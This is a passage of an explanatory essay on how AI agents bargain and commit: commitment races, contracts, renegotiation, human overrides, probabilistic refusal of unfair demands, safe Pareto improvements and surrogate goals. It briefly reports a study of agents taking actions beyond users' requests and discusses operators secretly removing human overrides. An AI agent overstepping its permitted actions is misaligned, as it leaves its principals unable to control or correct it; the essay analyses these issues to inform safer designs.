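A regulator could also ban commitments to harm someone else at a loss to oneself. This would cover the earlier example, in which A threatened to delete B's data, so that B would lose 40 points and A would lose 5. A might try to get around the ban by scheduling the deletion first and then promising to stop it for 80 points. The regulator would therefore have to compare B's position with what it would have been if A had left B alone. The ban also wouldn't stop A from locking in a refusal to accept less than 80, which gets A the same share without deleting anything.

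Hammond and colleagues propose specifying where AI agents may make commitments and of what kinds. They acknowledge that it isn't always clear which commitments are desirable, even when people make them. A state that refuses to negotiate with terrorists, for example, might lose some lives but save more in the long run. They also suggest deciding who is liable for the harm agents cause. Liability would give owners a reason to avoid reckless commitments that nobody had thought to ban.

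The ability to commit can also expose an agent to coercion. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a state with very powerful AI could reassure other states that it won't use the AI against them. If the United States could make binding commitments about its AI, adversaries might more easily coerce it into making particular ones, because a state that can't bind itself can't give in to a demand to do so. A treaty body could reduce this risk by enforcing only a short list of commitments, such as respecting other states' sovereignty, but adversaries could still press for other commitments outside the treaty.

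### Simultaneous commitment

A shared deadline can stop a faster agent from locking in its demand first. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) describes sealed-bid auction rules that software can enforce. Each agent submits its bid with a cryptographic fingerprint, and no other bidder sees the bid before bidding closes. Each agent then reveals its bid and a random number used to make the fingerprint, which proves that it hasn't changed the bid. Software between the agents blocks any message that breaks the rules.

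The same method could handle locked demands. If B could see A's fingerprint early, A could prove what it had submitted by sending B its demand and random number before the deadline. A would then be the leader again. The marketplace can prevent this by hiding the fingerprints until the deadline or by letting agents replace their submissions until then. But A could still bind itself outside the marketplace and show B that commitment.

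A shared deadline also prevents B from seeing A's lock and backing down, so it can cause the clashes that lowered the total to 64 points. The marketplace could avoid this loss by canceling both locks whenever both hold. If the agents then split the points evenly, each does best by trying to lock every time. At success rates of 0.9 and 0.3, A expects 68 points and B 32. If both rates are 0.9, each expects 50 and no points are lost. Equal access therefore works much better when the marketplace cancels clashing locks, but the marketplace can't cancel locks made outside it.

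Even a well-designed rule may not make agents behave as theory predicts. Albayaydh and Zhao tested two Llama models in an auction where each bidder's best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to it. In 30 auctions for each model, the bidder with the highest value always won. One model's winning bid exactly matched the bidder's value every time, but the other's did so only once. The study was small, and both models came from the same developer. Still, an auditor who checked only who won would have missed this difference, so a marketplace should test how agents bid whenever it admits a new model.

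### Contracts that both sides must sign

If a commitment takes effect only when both sides sign, neither can use it to impose a demand. In the running example, A and B get 50 points each without a contract, so B has no reason to sign one that gives it 20.

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, trained simple learning agents under a rule of this kind. On each turn:

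1. Every agent proposes an action for itself.
2. Every agent sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to them.
3. If all of them commit, they carry out the proposals. Otherwise, each chooses freely.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these agents learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation, and to reject the plan and defect if the other agent proposed to defect. Agents that learned without any such rule ended up defecting. In another game, one player could gain 2 points only if the other lost 1. No single-turn deal could benefit both, but agents that could commit for several turns learned to alternate, which gave each an average of half a point per turn. So a marketplace that permits only very short contracts may prevent useful deals.

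Mutual defection is still an equilibrium under this rule. Zhu and colleagues therefore tested a version of their training that penalised proposals that would leave any agent worse off than if it acted without a commitment. With this addition, agents almost always agreed in games of up to ten players. But all the agents learned by the same method, so the results don't show how well a weaker agent would do against a stronger one.

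*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* tests contracts between language models in a game called CT-Bench. Two players cross a small board of coloured squares and pay for each move with a chip of the matching colour. One starts with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue. A player scores 20 points for reaching the goal, plus 5 for each chip it has left, but nothing if it doesn't get there. The players can promise to pay for each other's moves, but without a contract they failed to pay 32 per cent of the time on average.

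The experiment added three types of contract:

- A *programmatic trading contract* lists the squares each player will pay for. Software transfers the chips automatically, and a player that can't pay scores zero.
- A *natural-language trading contract* is the conversation in which the players agreed. Another model reads it each turn and decides whether it covers the proposed move.
- A *programmatic points contract* transfers up to 20 of the points that a player earns by finishing.

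On 40 of the 80 boards, the red player could reach the goal alone, but the blue player needed at least one of red's chips. With programmatic trading contracts, the blue player scored 68 per cent more on these boards than without a contract, while the red player's score didn't change significantly. In 49 per cent of cases, the players agreed to supply each other with chips for the same number of squares, although red needed less help.

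Points contracts were much more unequal. On 39 per cent of boards, only one player received any points from the other. When red made take-it-or-leave-it offers on the boards where blue depended on it, red finished 7.4 points ahead on average. A marketplace's rules on what contracts may transfer can therefore affect how much a party gains from a strong bargaining position. The parties could evade such a limit by making a side payment elsewhere.

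Contracts also need clear terms. On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both reached the goal 61 per cent of the time without a contract, 79 per cent with a programmatic trading contract, and 46 per cent with a natural-language contract. The models often declined further trades because they had a natural-language contract, even when it didn't cover all the chips they needed.

Each of the six models played only against a copy of itself, so CT-Bench can't show whether contracts help the less capable model. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* suggests that the models playing red may have missed contracts that would have let them use their stronger position. A more capable model might spot those contracts.

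Requiring two signatures also does little if A can bind itself separately. A could first use an outside contract to commit to refusing anything under 80, and then offer B a joint contract for 80–20. B would sign, because 20 points is better than none.

### The right to renegotiate

If the parties can easily replace a contract, it may not protect someone who spends money relying on it. Economists call this the *hold-up problem*. Yao and colleagues studied a seller that could spend $8,000 adapting a product for one buyer. The adaptation would raise the product's value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000, but nobody else would want it. Once the seller had spent the money, the buyer could offer almost nothing, and the seller would still do better to accept than to refuse.

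One remedy is an option that lets the buyer purchase the product for $15,000 and rules out any other sale. The buyer uses the option only if the seller has adapted the product, so the seller can spend $8,000 on adapting it and make a $7,000 profit. But if the buyer can ignore the option and make a new offer, the seller has the same problem as it would without the option.

Yao and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol play this game under five sets of terms and compared the models with people in an experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz (2011).

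| Terms | People: seller invested | AI agents: seller invested |
|---|---|---|
| **No contract** | 41.5% | 0% |
| **A non-binding reference price of $15,000** | Not tested | 0% |
| **A fixed price of $15,000** | 23.4% | 0% |
| **An option at $15,000, with no other sale allowed** | 90.9% | 100% |
| **The same option, but the buyer can make a new offer** | 67.2% | 0% |

The right to renegotiate cut investment by AI agents from 100 per cent to zero, while people still invested in about two thirds of cases. Removing the instruction to maximise profit didn't change the agents' investment under either option or without a contract. When the researchers changed the numbers so that the buyer would use the option even for an unadapted product, all 48 sellers declined to invest, so the agents weren't investing just because they had an option.

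The agents played each game only once and had no reputations to protect, and GPT-6.1 Sol took part in every game. Renegotiable contracts might work better between agents that expect to meet again. Still, a contract that works between people may not work between agents.

Requiring both sides to consent to a new deal wouldn't solve this problem. The seller does consent, because by then even $1,000 is better than nothing. But when the stronger side has locked in a demand, being able to change the terms by mutual consent helps the weaker side. If A has locked in 80 but can cancel the lock with B's agreement, B can hold out for 50. A would rather cancel and take 50 than get nothing, so the lock gives A no more leverage than simply announcing the demand.

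A marketplace should let agents renegotiate one-sided demands but not contracts that protect money someone has already spent. A buyer might evade the ban on renegotiating those contracts by letting its option lapse and returning through another company, so the ban has to cover all of the owner's agents.

Making every commitment permanent would be risky too. Hammond and colleagues mention the restaurant chain Red Lobster, whose "Endless Shrimp" offer some have blamed for its bankruptcy. Fixed terms are a possible compromise. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that would hold AI hardware to rules for a fixed period. Even the user couldn't cancel the rules, and the devices could prove to others that the rules were in force. Each party could make its commitment conditional on the other's and promise to renew it early. If states had to renew a one-year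 commitment three months before it expired, they would have three months' warning when another state didn't renew. A state could still get round the agreement by using hardware without these devices.

### Messages, identity and reputation

Non-binding messages can sometimes help agents cooperate. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), four small open models played ten-round games, with or without a one-sentence message before each choice. The models changed their action between rounds 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent of the time with them. With messages, the pairs also cooperated more, and their average scores rose in all four types of game. Messages made behaviour less stable in five of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and all five involved social or team settings.

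Without messages, two of the models changed their action more than 90 per cent of the time, so much of the average improvement came from correcting their unusually erratic play. By contrast, naming a non-binding price had no effect on investment by the frontier models in Yao and colleagues' study. Messages may help agents to coordinate, but agents can lie in them, and they don't stop a buyer from exploiting a seller that has already spent its money.

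Reputation might stop a more capable agent from using commitment to its advantage. Hammond and colleagues suggest giving each agent a unique identifier, so that others can look up how it has behaved. They accept that an agent could also build a reputation for carrying out threats, but it would have to bear the losses from carrying them out and escape punishment afterwards. They therefore expect reputation to favour cooperation in many cases.

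An agent can escape a bad reputation by returning under a new name. Suppose B has done some work and A owes it 50 points. If A would lose 5 points in each of its next 20 deals by breaking its promise, it does better to pay. But if A can get a new identity for 10 points, it can keep the 50 and start again. A marketplace could charge more than 50 points for a new identity, although this would also keep out honest newcomers with little money. It could instead link every agent to a verified owner, so owners would need to set up new companies to escape their records.

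### Human override

If an agent has committed itself by mistake, a person who can override it may prevent a disaster. But the possibility of an override also makes the commitment less credible.

The Soviet Perimeter system, built to guarantee retaliation, shows both the benefit and the drawback of human control. Its sensors detect signs of a nuclear strike, such as light, radiation, pressure and seismic shocks. A person with the power to stop a launch could prevent a war started by a false alarm, but might also refuse to retaliate after a real attack. An attacker who expected that refusal would have less to fear.

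In the running example, suppose A has locked in a demand for 80, but A's operator may override the lock and accept 50 if B holds out. B gets 20 points by conceding and expects 50r points from holding out, where r is the probability it assigns to an override. If r is below 0.4, B still concedes, so the possibility of an override doesn't change the outcome. If the operator always steps in, B holds out and A gets 50. The operator can then raise A's payoff to 80 by removing the override.

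Removing the override may harm others. Suppose that without it, 2 per cent of A's commitments cause an accident in which A loses 500 points and bystanders lose 2,000. On average, A loses 10 points to accidents but gains 30 from its stronger position, so its operator removes the override. B loses 30 points, and bystanders lose 40. If B's operator does the same and both locks work 90 per cent of the time, A and B expect only 32 points each in the symmetric equilibrium, even before counting accidents. Both operators would be better off under a rule that made them keep their overrides, but each would gain by secretly removing its own.

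An operator can also keep an override but rarely use it. Hammond and colleagues describe how an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to intervene but trusted the system. Ordinary users can be passive too. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) asked people to write rules for what an agent could do. Most of their rules required the agent to ask them each time, and they then approved many actions that went beyond their original requests. An inspector therefore needs to test both whether people have the power to stop mistaken commitments and whether they use it.

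The timing of human review matters as much as whether it happens. If A's operator could cancel an escrow payment after B had done the work, B might refuse to start. The operator should therefore approve a promise before it takes effect and have no right to cancel it once B has relied on it. If an agent threatens to do something irreversible, a person must be able to stop it until the last moment, even though this weakens the threat. Hammond and colleagues point to existing efforts to keep AI out of the nuclear chain of command, and suggest that people may need to stay involved in other high-stakes decisions too. A treaty requiring human overrides would need inspections of every member, because a state that secretly removed its override could carry out threats that the others could not.

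## Building agents that resist extortion and avoid costly conflict

Rules can't reach every commitment, but A's locked demand for 80 pays only if B gives in to it, and B's developer can decide how B responds. (All the numbers for A and B are again illustrations.)

### Refusing some of the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI safety, has suggested that an agent should accept an unfair demand just rarely enough that the other side gains nothing by making it. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 points, and B would accept an even split as fair, but A demands 80. A would have got 50 points by asking for an even split. If B accepts the demand for 80 with probability p, A expects 80p points, which is less than 50 whenever p is below 62.5 per cent. If B accepts 60 per cent of the time, for example, A expects 48 points and B expects 12.

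For any demand above 50, the limit is 50 divided by the demand:

| A demands | B must accept less often than | If B accepts | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 90.9% | 90% | 49.5 | 40.5 |
| 60 | 83.3% | 80% | 48 | 32 |
| 80 | 62.5% | 60% | 48 | 12 |
| 99 | 50.5% | 50% | 49.5 | 0.5 |

B could also deter A by refusing any offer under 50, but B would then get nothing if A asked for 55 by mistake. With probabilistic refusal, B would still get 40.5 points on average. For probabilistic refusal to work, A must know B's probabilities before choosing its demand and must not be able to see or influence the random draw.

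The limit also depends on what A gets when B refuses. If A could then collect 30 points elsewhere and B still considered 50 fair, B would have to accept a demand for 80 points less than 40 per cent of the time to keep A from gaining by it. If B accepted 60 per cent of the time, A could expect 60 points from the demand, more than the 50 it would get by asking for a fair share.

Threats are harder to deter when carrying them out does little harm to the agent making them. In the earlier example, A threatened to delete B's data unless B conceded 80 points. If B refuses and A carries out the threat, A ends with 45 points and B with 10. If p is the probability that B concedes, A expects 80p + 45(1 − p) points from making the threat, which is below 50 only if p is below about 14 per cent. To deter the threat, B would have to refuse about six times out of seven, and it would lose its data each time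 A carried out the threat.

### When the two sides disagree about what is fair

An agent that demands more than half may honestly believe that it deserves more. In an earlier example, A's standard of fairness gave A 67 points out of 100, and B's standard gave each of them 50. If both insist, they never reach a deal. If B instead accepts A's demand 74 per cent of the time, A expects 49.6 points, slightly less than it would get from an even split, so it gains nothing by adopting a standard that favours it. B expects 24.4 points, and about a quarter of the talks still fail.

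In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky describes a version that doesn't rely on chance. Two agents play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which they get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. One agent considers 12 each fair. The other sincerely thinks it should get 13 and the first agent 11. If the first agent agreed to that, it would reward others for skewing their ideas of fairness. It can safely accept a deal that gives it 10 and the other agent 11. Both then get more than 8, but the other agent gets less than the 12 it could have had. Yudkowsky's principle is to accept an unfair bargain only if both sides do worse than they would under a fair one.

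In the comments on the post, one reader proposed giving each side whatever the other thinks it deserves. A would get 50 points and B would get 33, which wastes less than failed talks. But A would get 50 whether it claimed 67 for itself or 50, so it would have no reason to be fair to B. Another reader therefore defended Yudkowsky's version, in which A loses at least a little by claiming more. *Cooperative Oracles* formalises the idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited.

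### Against a demander that committed first

Refusal works by changing what A chooses to demand. If A has already locked in a demand for 80 points, B gets 20 by always accepting but averages only 12 by accepting 60 per cent of the time. If B made an exception for agents that have already committed, however, every agent would have a reason to commit early.

B benefits from this policy if enough of the agents it expects to meet will adjust their demands to it. Suppose a fraction f of agents have committed to demanding 80 regardless of B's policy, while the rest learn the policy and then choose their best demand. If B always accepts 80, every agent demands it and B gets 20. If B accepts 80 only 60 per cent of the time, the agents that learn its policy demand 50, while the committed agents still demand 80 and leave B with an average of 12. B's overall average is then 50(1 − f) + 12f, or 50 −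 38f, which is more than 20 as long as f is below about 79 per cent.

As in any commitment race, A also has a reason to lock in its demand without looking at B's policy. Probabilistic refusal doesn't remove that incentive, so the case for it depends on enough other agents looking at the policy before they commit.

### Making failed bargaining less costly

Two countries on the brink of war over territory might agree to a lottery instead, in which each country's chance of winning the territory is the same as its chance of winning the war. Neither has to give up any of its bargaining power, and neither has to fight. This is an example of a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to how agents bargain that leaves every side at least as well off, however the original bargaining would have gone. (A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.)

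*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced safe Pareto improvements for people who send representatives to play a game for them. By default, each person tells their representative to play as well as possible. The people can instead agree to restrict the representatives to certain actions, or tell them to value the outcomes differently. They want instructions that are sure to help, even if they can't predict how the representatives will play.

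An ordinary deal doesn't have this property. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of choosing between letting Alice and Bob play Chicken and giving each of them $5. Which option is better depends on how they would have played Chicken. If each expects the other to swerve, they may both turn down a deal that would have prevented a crash.

A safe Pareto improvement avoids this problem by changing the payoffs without changing the strategic situation. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken, with player 1's payoff first:

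| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Player 1 swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Player 2 always does better by swerving than by conceding, so it would never concede, and the 8 points are out of reach. The players can get at them by making binding commitments before they play. They then choose "dare" or "swerve" as mere words, and their commitments determine what they actually do and pay. The new payoffs are:

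| | Player 2 says "dare" | Player 2 says "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 says "dare"** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **Player 1 says "swerve"** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

For example, if player 1 says "dare" and player 2 says "swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 gives it 3, leaving player 1 with 5 and player 2 with 3. If both say "dare", they hold a lottery in which both crash with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise, for an average payoff of −2 each.

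Each new payoff is half the original, plus 2.5. Multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change which choices are best for that player, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the players will choose as they would have in the original game. Nobody gets less than before in any of the four cases. The players have to keep some risk of a crash because removing it would make daring more attractive.

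Payments alone can't produce a safe Pareto improvement in the running example. When at most one agent is locked, A and B already share all 100 points, so one can gain only if the other loses. Each agent's payoffs of 20, 50 and 80 must therefore stay the same. A rule that multiplies every payoff by one number and adds another can leave those three unchanged only if it leaves every payoff unchanged, so both agents still get 0 in a clash.

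In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's solution, if both locks hold, the agents collect the 100 points and give them all to an outsider who bought the right to them in advance. In the earlier symmetric equilibrium, each agent expected 32 points and conflict occurred 36 per cent of the time. An outsider who expected both locks to hold equally often would pay up to 36 points. If the agents split that payment equally, each expects 50 points in total. When both locks hold, the agents still get nothing beyond their share of the payment, so they have as much reason to avoid that outcome as before.

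This works only if selling the right doesn't affect how the agents play. The agents must not make other commitments before the sale, because they could use these to raise the price by making a clash more likely. The buyer must have no influence over the agents, and the price should stay hidden until they have played, so that they can't infer the buyer's expectations from it. As with any bet, the buyer may lose money.

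Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on two-player games with random payoffs, using 50,000 games of each size, from three to nine actions per player. Methods that allowed payments found safe Pareto improvements much more often than earlier methods did. But payments also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on an improvement, since each would prefer a different one.

### Programs that renegotiate

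*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) applies the idea to program games, in which each player's program can read the other's. In one example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between their principals. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the principals don't meet and both get 0. Each principal may submit a program that always insists on that principal's favourite slot, expecting the other's program to yield.

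A renegotiation program adds a fallback to whatever program the principal would have submitted:

1. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it runs the original program.
2. If so, it works out what the two original programs would do against each other.
3. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they do what the original programs would have done.

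Here, the original programs would choose slots 1 and 2, so the assistants could renegotiate to slot 3 and get 1 each. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player does at least as well, by its own estimate, with some renegotiation program as without one. They assume that players don't expect to be punished merely for being willing to renegotiate. Under this assumption, a program that doesn't propose the same improvement responds to the renegotiation program as it would have responded to the original one.

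The players still have to propose the same improvement, which could become another bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by letting each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program's set. The programs then choose an outcome in both sets. Under similar assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player is guaranteed at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the scheduling example, this is 1 point each.

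That guarantee can be worth very little. If A and B can divide 100 points in any way, giving all of them to one agent is efficient, so each agent is guaranteed only 0. If the only possible deals were 80–20, 50–50 and 20–80, each would be guaranteed 20.

Making a clash less damaging can also encourage higher demands. Suppose a clash now gives A and B 20 points each instead of 0, and their locks still hold 90 per cent of the time. Against an agent that tries to lock, an agent that holds back expects 23 points, but one that also tries now expects 25.7. Trying is now the better choice whatever the other agent does, so both try, and each expects 25.7 points instead of the 32 it expected when a clash left them with nothing.

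The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between AI systems, discusses this problem in its 2026 agenda on safe Pareto improvements. It expects agents to accept such an improvement only if taking part doesn't lead the other side to demand more. In one version of this condition, an agent's demands must not depend on whether the other side takes part, and in another, they must not depend on whether the agent expects it to. The Center hasn't settled which version AI developers would have to satisfy.

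### Redirecting threats with surrogate goals

A *surrogate goal* is a harmless goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten it instead of what the agent's principal values. Tobias Baumann described the idea in 2017. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless his agent leaves a local market. If Bob has made his agent dislike Alice burning $100 of her own money just as much, she can threaten to do that instead. She is just as likely to get her way, but if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

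Suppose A threatens to delete B's data, which would make A lose 5 points. As a defence, B's developer could make B respond to a threat by A to destroy 5 of A's own points just as it would to the threat to delete the data. Suppose B gives in to either threat 70 per cent of the time.

| | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|
| **A threatens to delete B's data** | 69.5 | 17 |
| **A threatens to destroy 5 of its own points** | 69.5 | 29 |

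B gains 12 points on average because it keeps its data when it refuses. But since B loses nothing real when A carries out a harmless threat, B's developer might be tempted to make it refuse such threats every time. A would then go back to threatening the data, so the surrogate goal protects B only if A believes that B treats both kinds of threat alike.

Even then, A has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, since it gets 69.5 points from either one. B's developer could create a reason by making B slightly less likely to give in to real threats. But if A doesn't understand the surrogate goal and threatens the data anyway, that change leads to more deletions. The developer could instead choose a surrogate threat that A loses slightly less by carrying out.

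### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether a language model can treat the two kinds of threat alike. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the money that spreading the rumours would have cost it. The models could only give in or refuse.

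Oesterheld and colleagues compared these methods:

- **Prompting:** instructions explain surrogate goals and ask the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** further training teaches the model to answer a surrogate threat as it would answer the real one.
- **Three steps:** the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the matching real threat, and then responds to the translation. Each step takes place in a separate conversation, so the model doesn't know about the surrogate when it decides.
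- **Three steps with trained translation:** this is the same procedure, but with a model fine-tuned to do the translating.

They sampled each model 20 times per scenario and compared how often it gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the real one. Fine-tuning gave the closest match, followed closely by the three-step method. Prompting did much worse with every model. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to real threats almost unchanged.

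The three-step method had the smallest side effects. In 1,216 further scenarios, a model could stop money from burning, but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the model's choices by about 1 to 5 percentage points. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points, and prompting by a little over 5 when the model reasoned step by step and by more than 10 when it didn't. Prompting also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on some capability tests, apparently because the model refused more questions. The other methods had little or no effect on capability scores.

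The tests used models from 2023 and 2024, so developers would need to repeat them on current ones. GPT-3.5 often refused to translate threats, so the three-step method produced usable answers in only 55 of its 101 scenarios. Before testing any method, Oesterheld and colleagues had to adjust their standard prompt, because some models never gave in to threats and others gave in to pointless ones. Real threats may be harder to translate. For instance, if B could answer a threat of negative advertisements with its own campaign, it isn't clear what the matching response to burning money would be.

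The experiment shows that a model can respond to both kinds of threat in nearly the same way. But no one in the experiment chose which threat to make, so it doesn't show that other agents would believe the model responds this way and switch to the harmless kind.

### Less damage, but the same bargaining power

None of these improvements stops A from getting the larger share. In the surrogate-goal example, B still gives in 70 per cent of the time, and A still gets 80 points whenever B does. The renegotiation programs take effect only if the original programs would have wasted something, and an 80–20 deal wastes nothing. More generally, a change that leaves every side at least as well off can't take points from A to give to B.

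The Center on Long-Term Risk considers this an advantage. Since each side makes the same demands as before, the improvement doesn't make a clash more likely or either side easier to exploit. A stronger agent also has little reason to object to it. But a designer who wants a more equal division has to change the demands, for example through probabilistic refusal or limits on what agents may commit to.

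In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's version of Chicken, the same player still swerves when payments are allowed, and the one who dares still gets 5 points. The game might seem to be an exception because the gap between them falls from 4 points to 2, but it falls because the players use the payments to share points they couldn't reach before.

### Disclosing private information on conditions

Talks can also fail because one side doesn't know what the other would accept. In an earlier example, B had a one-in-four chance of holding another offer worth 30 points, and A couldn't tell whether it did. A's best demand was 99, which B refused whenever it had the other offer. B could have kept the talks from failing by proving it had the offer. But an agent that reveals what it would accept also makes it easier for the other side to take everything above that amount.

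In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) study agents that can choose to disclose private information only if the other side has committed to a suitable response. They prove that, under certain conditions, such agents can reach efficient outcomes without a mediator. They also show how programs could do this in an approximate equilibrium, where no agent can gain more than a small amount by switching to another program.

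Suppose A's program is bound to lower its demand to 69 if B proves that it has the other offer, and B would not disclose the offer otherwise. When B has the offer, it now gets 31 points from a deal with A instead of 30 from the other offer, so no deals fail. A's average rises from 74.25 to 91.5 points, but B's rises only from 8.25 to 8.5. If A's program instead divided the gain from each deal evenly, A would average 46.25 and B 53.75. Both arrangements are efficient, so conditional disclosure doesn't determine how the gains are divided.

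Sharing private information this way also depends on checks that can be hard to make. A has to be able to check B's information, or B would claim to have another offer when it didn't. A can easily check a signed offer, but B may be unable to prove how much it values a deal. B also has to check that A's program will use the information only as agreed. If A can copy the information and use it in later negotiations, B may lose more than it gained by sharing it.

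### Choosing a policy

A developer can start from what is most likely to go wrong.

| Problem | Policy | What the other side must be able to check | If it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A demand for too large a share** | Probabilistic refusal | How often the agent accepts | Good deals fail |
| **A threat to cause damage** | Surrogate goal | That the agent treats both threats alike | The threatener carries out the real threat, or the agent protects the surrogate when nobody is threatening it |
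| **Incompatible demands** | Renegotiation or another safe Pareto improvement | The program, or the promise to accept the new outcome | Both sides demand more |
| **Hidden information** | Conditional disclosure | The information itself | The other side misuses it |

Probabilistic refusal needs the least verification, because others can learn the policy from experience. If B accepts demands for 80 only 60 per cent of the time, A has a 92 per cent chance of meeting at least one refusal in five attempts. But A might need more than a thousand attempts to tell an acceptance rate of 60 per cent from one of 62.5, so B's developer should set the rate well below 62.5. Accepting half the time instead of 60 per cent lowers A's expected payoff from 48 points to 40, and B's only from 12 to 10.

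Renegotiation programs work only if each side can read the other's code. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) develops safe Pareto improvements that rely instead on promises the other side can check afterwards by observing the agents' actions. These improvements suit agents that would face a heavy penalty for breaking a promise, such as losing a deposit.

Errors matter most when the other side can do serious damage. An agent that refuses 40 per cent of unfair demands may be acceptable if a refusal only means buying from someone else. If each refusal could lead a threatener to destroy a hospital's records, the developer should look for a surrogate goal that the threatener will believe the agent holds, and keep the records backed up in case the threatener doesn't believe it.

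The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. If B fixes its demands first and adopts the surrogate goal later, then B had nothing to lose from the later threats when it chose its demands. A developer could also block a surrogate goal by accident, for example by forbidding an AI system to change its values without human approval, even when no human can be reached. The Center thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements anyway, but it has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about them. It plans to test models for commitments that would rule out such improvements.

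Developers should also check how the policies interact. Suppose B accepts demands for 80 points only 60 per cent of the time, and then agrees to a fallback that gives each agent 20 points when talks fail. A now expects 56 points from demanding 80, so the demand is worthwhile again. B could deter A by accepting less than half the time. It would lose nothing by refusing, since it gets 20 points either way. But A could foresee this and reject the fallback.
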